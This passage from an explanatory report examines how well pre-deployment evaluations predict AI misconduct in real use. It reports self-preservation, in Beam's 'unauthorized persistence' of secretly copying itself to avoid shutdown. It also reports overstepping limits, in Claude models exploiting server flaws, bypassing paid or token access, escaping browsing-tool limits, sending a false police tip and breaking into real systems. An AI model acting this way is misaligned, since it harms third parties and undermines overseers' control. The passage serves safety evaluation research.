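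The equation failed for violent wrongdoing. The three earlier models failed 1.8%, 4.1% and 2.1% of the prompts, and their real rates were 35.2, 19.7 and 24.9 per 100,000, respectively. The model with the worst score had the lowest real rate, so the fitted value of a is negative, at about −0.6. Taken literally, this means that a model that does worse on the test will behave better in use. Three models are too few to tell whether this pattern is real or due to chance.

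GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, whereas the best earlier model failed 7.7%. The equation had to extrapolate far beyond the scores it was fitted to and gave a rate 16 times too low.

A conversion stops working when something changes the score without changing conduct in the same proportion. A developer might train a new model on the test scenarios or close copies, which would lower the score more than the real rate. A newer model might recognize the test more often, or users might bring it different tasks. The measurement can also change. OpenAI had to recompute GPT-5's scores because it had changed the graders. When a behavior appears for the first time, as calculator hacking did with GPT-5.1, there are no earlier data from which to fit a conversion.

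### Do replayed conversations look like tests?

Replays should trigger little evaluation awareness, because real users wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this on GPT-5.2 with three measures.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Its reasoning says that it is being evaluated | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
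| It reasons about how its work is graded or overseen | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rates in replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The traditional tests included undisguised mathematics exams and coding benchmarks, and the model's reasoning often mentioned obvious signs of testing, such as exam-style questions. Invented scenarios can be less conspicuous, as Souly and colleagues' simulated office was.

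Predicted rates can also be wrong even when the model shows no suspicion that it is being tested. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, although replays looked about as natural to the model as real use. Evaluation awareness is therefore only one reason test results can differ from behavior in deployment.

### Public conversations and the Beam report

Outside evaluators can't use a company's private records. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

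Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a behavior 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, which makes some kinds of deception harder to grade. Without that reasoning, the average error for such behaviors rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

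These results are good enough for a rough outside check, but they may overstate how well the method works. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, and the researchers tested the method only on OpenAI's models. WildChat also provides little evidence about agents.

The company Reflection used WildChat for a different comparison before it released its first model, Beam. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge model counted how often Beam said it was being tested, in the company's safety tests and on WildChat prompts. The rates were similar except on attempts to trick Beam into breaking its rules, where it sometimes pointed out the trick.

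The report describes the WildChat prompts as deployment prompts, but they don't come from Beam's own users. Reflection built Beam mainly for coding and agent work, which WildChat's old chatbot conversations hardly represent. More importantly, the comparison covers only remarks about testing, so it doesn't show whether Beam misbehaves as often in deployment as in the tests.

The missing comparison with deployment would matter most for results like Beam's 30% rate of "unauthorized persistence", which means keeping itself running without permission. All the violations came from one of three scenarios, in which Beam learns that a shutdown will interrupt its job, starts copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy can finish, and tells nobody. That scenario supplied roughly a third of the runs, so Beam probably did this in most runs of it. Several other models scored zero only because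 they never noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Reflection says that these rates don't establish what Beam would do in deployment, where the same opportunity may never arise.

Reflection has also begun a trial that could produce better evidence. Beam runs a vending business in the company's New York office, where it sets prices, finds suppliers and deals with employees. The research company Andon Labs caps Beam's spending and requires human approval for bank transfers, so the researchers record what Beam attempts as well as what it achieves. They plan to turn selected moments into scenarios and run them many times with Beam and other models. They will then be able to compare the results with what Beam did in those moments with real customers and real money.

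### Rare acts, long tasks and new uses

Suppose misconduct occurs independently in a share p of runs. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If n runs produce no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

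| Rate to rule out | Runs needed without a single case |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

Even if the grader found no cases in 300,000 runs, a service that handles ten million conversations a day could still have up to 100 cases daily. The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches half of them, the evaluator needs twice as many runs.

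The same limit applies to finding new kinds of misbehavior. The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found none, but the researchers could rule out only those more common than about 3 in 100,000. This bound is higher than 3 ÷ 700,000 because they assumed the audit would reliably notice a new behavior only if it occurred at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new behaviors at once.

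Evaluators can reach lower rates by sampling risky situations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a threat to shut the model down, 3,000 clean runs of such conversations limit the misconduct rate within them to 1 in 1,000. Their contribution to the overall rate is then at most

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million

Random sampling would need three million runs to set the same limit. But the evaluator has to know which situations are risky, and the result doesn't measure the danger in the others.

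Long tasks are also difficult to replay because a replay normally covers only the next response, whereas an agent may call tools hundreds of times and change files as it goes. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

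The researchers tested the simulator's realism by asking another copy of GPT-5.4 to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the judge and the simulator were the same model and may share blind spots. The researchers also used only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code.

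Companies that deploy agents face the same difficulty. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents in simulation before they serve customers. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes, and Nubank has used these tests to find failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But any tool that would change something returns an invented response, so the simulation can't show how the agent's actions would affect real accounts. Nubank still relies on live evaluation before deciding what to deploy.

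Replaying past conversations cannot test how a model behaves in new uses. If the supplier lets its next model approve refunds as well as write reports, last year's conversations will include no refund decisions. People also find new uses for a more capable model on their own, and a new kind of misconduct may first become possible in these uses.

### Accidents on real websites

Field evidence about rarer and more serious acts comes mostly from accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of accident. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government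 agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal impact.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." It left the name and contact fields empty.

In a test with live internet access, a model's actions can have real effects, even if the evaluator intended the scenario to be hypothetical. The police department received the false tip Claude sent, whereas a survey respondent who says he would send one hasn't acted. No behavioral benchmark is needed to show that such conduct can happen, because it already has. How well these cases predict behavior in deployment still depends on the task the model was given and how it interpreted the situation.

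| Setting | What the model had been told | What its actions reached |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated office | That the work is real | Nothing outside the simulation |
| Misconfigured cybersecurity tests | That it was in a simulation without internet access | Other organizations' systems |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | To retrieve hidden data from a simulated network | Real people and organizations |

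The second row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four break-ins by Claude models. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but they did real harm. The incidents don't show whether Claude would have attacked systems it believed were real. They do show that a developer can't dismiss misconduct in a simulation as harmless unless the simulation is actually cut off from real systems.

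In the third case, the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as was its usual practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. This is one of the few such incidents with a known number of attempts, and it gives a rate of 21%. That rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because the runs all involved hacking challenges and the institute had disabled the safeguards that accompany Anthropic's general releases.

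The other incidents can't be used to calculate a rate, because the searches that found them started late and missed some cases. As Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity runs after OpenAI disclosed incidents of its own, and found three break-ins. In August, while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and no further case of similar severity turned up.

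Dividing four by 481 million would be meaningless, since the model had no chance to break into anything in most of those runs. The last search was deliberately broad, but it still relied on Claude to recognize break-ins in the transcripts it reviewed. The October cases are even harder to interpret because Anthropic withholds the organizations' names and many details to protect their systems, so outsiders can't rebuild the situations and check whether existing scenario tests would have predicted what Claude did.

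After these incidents, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects the public from further false tips, but it also makes the company's tests hypothetical again. Anthropic will have to use simulated websites to infer how its models behave on real ones.
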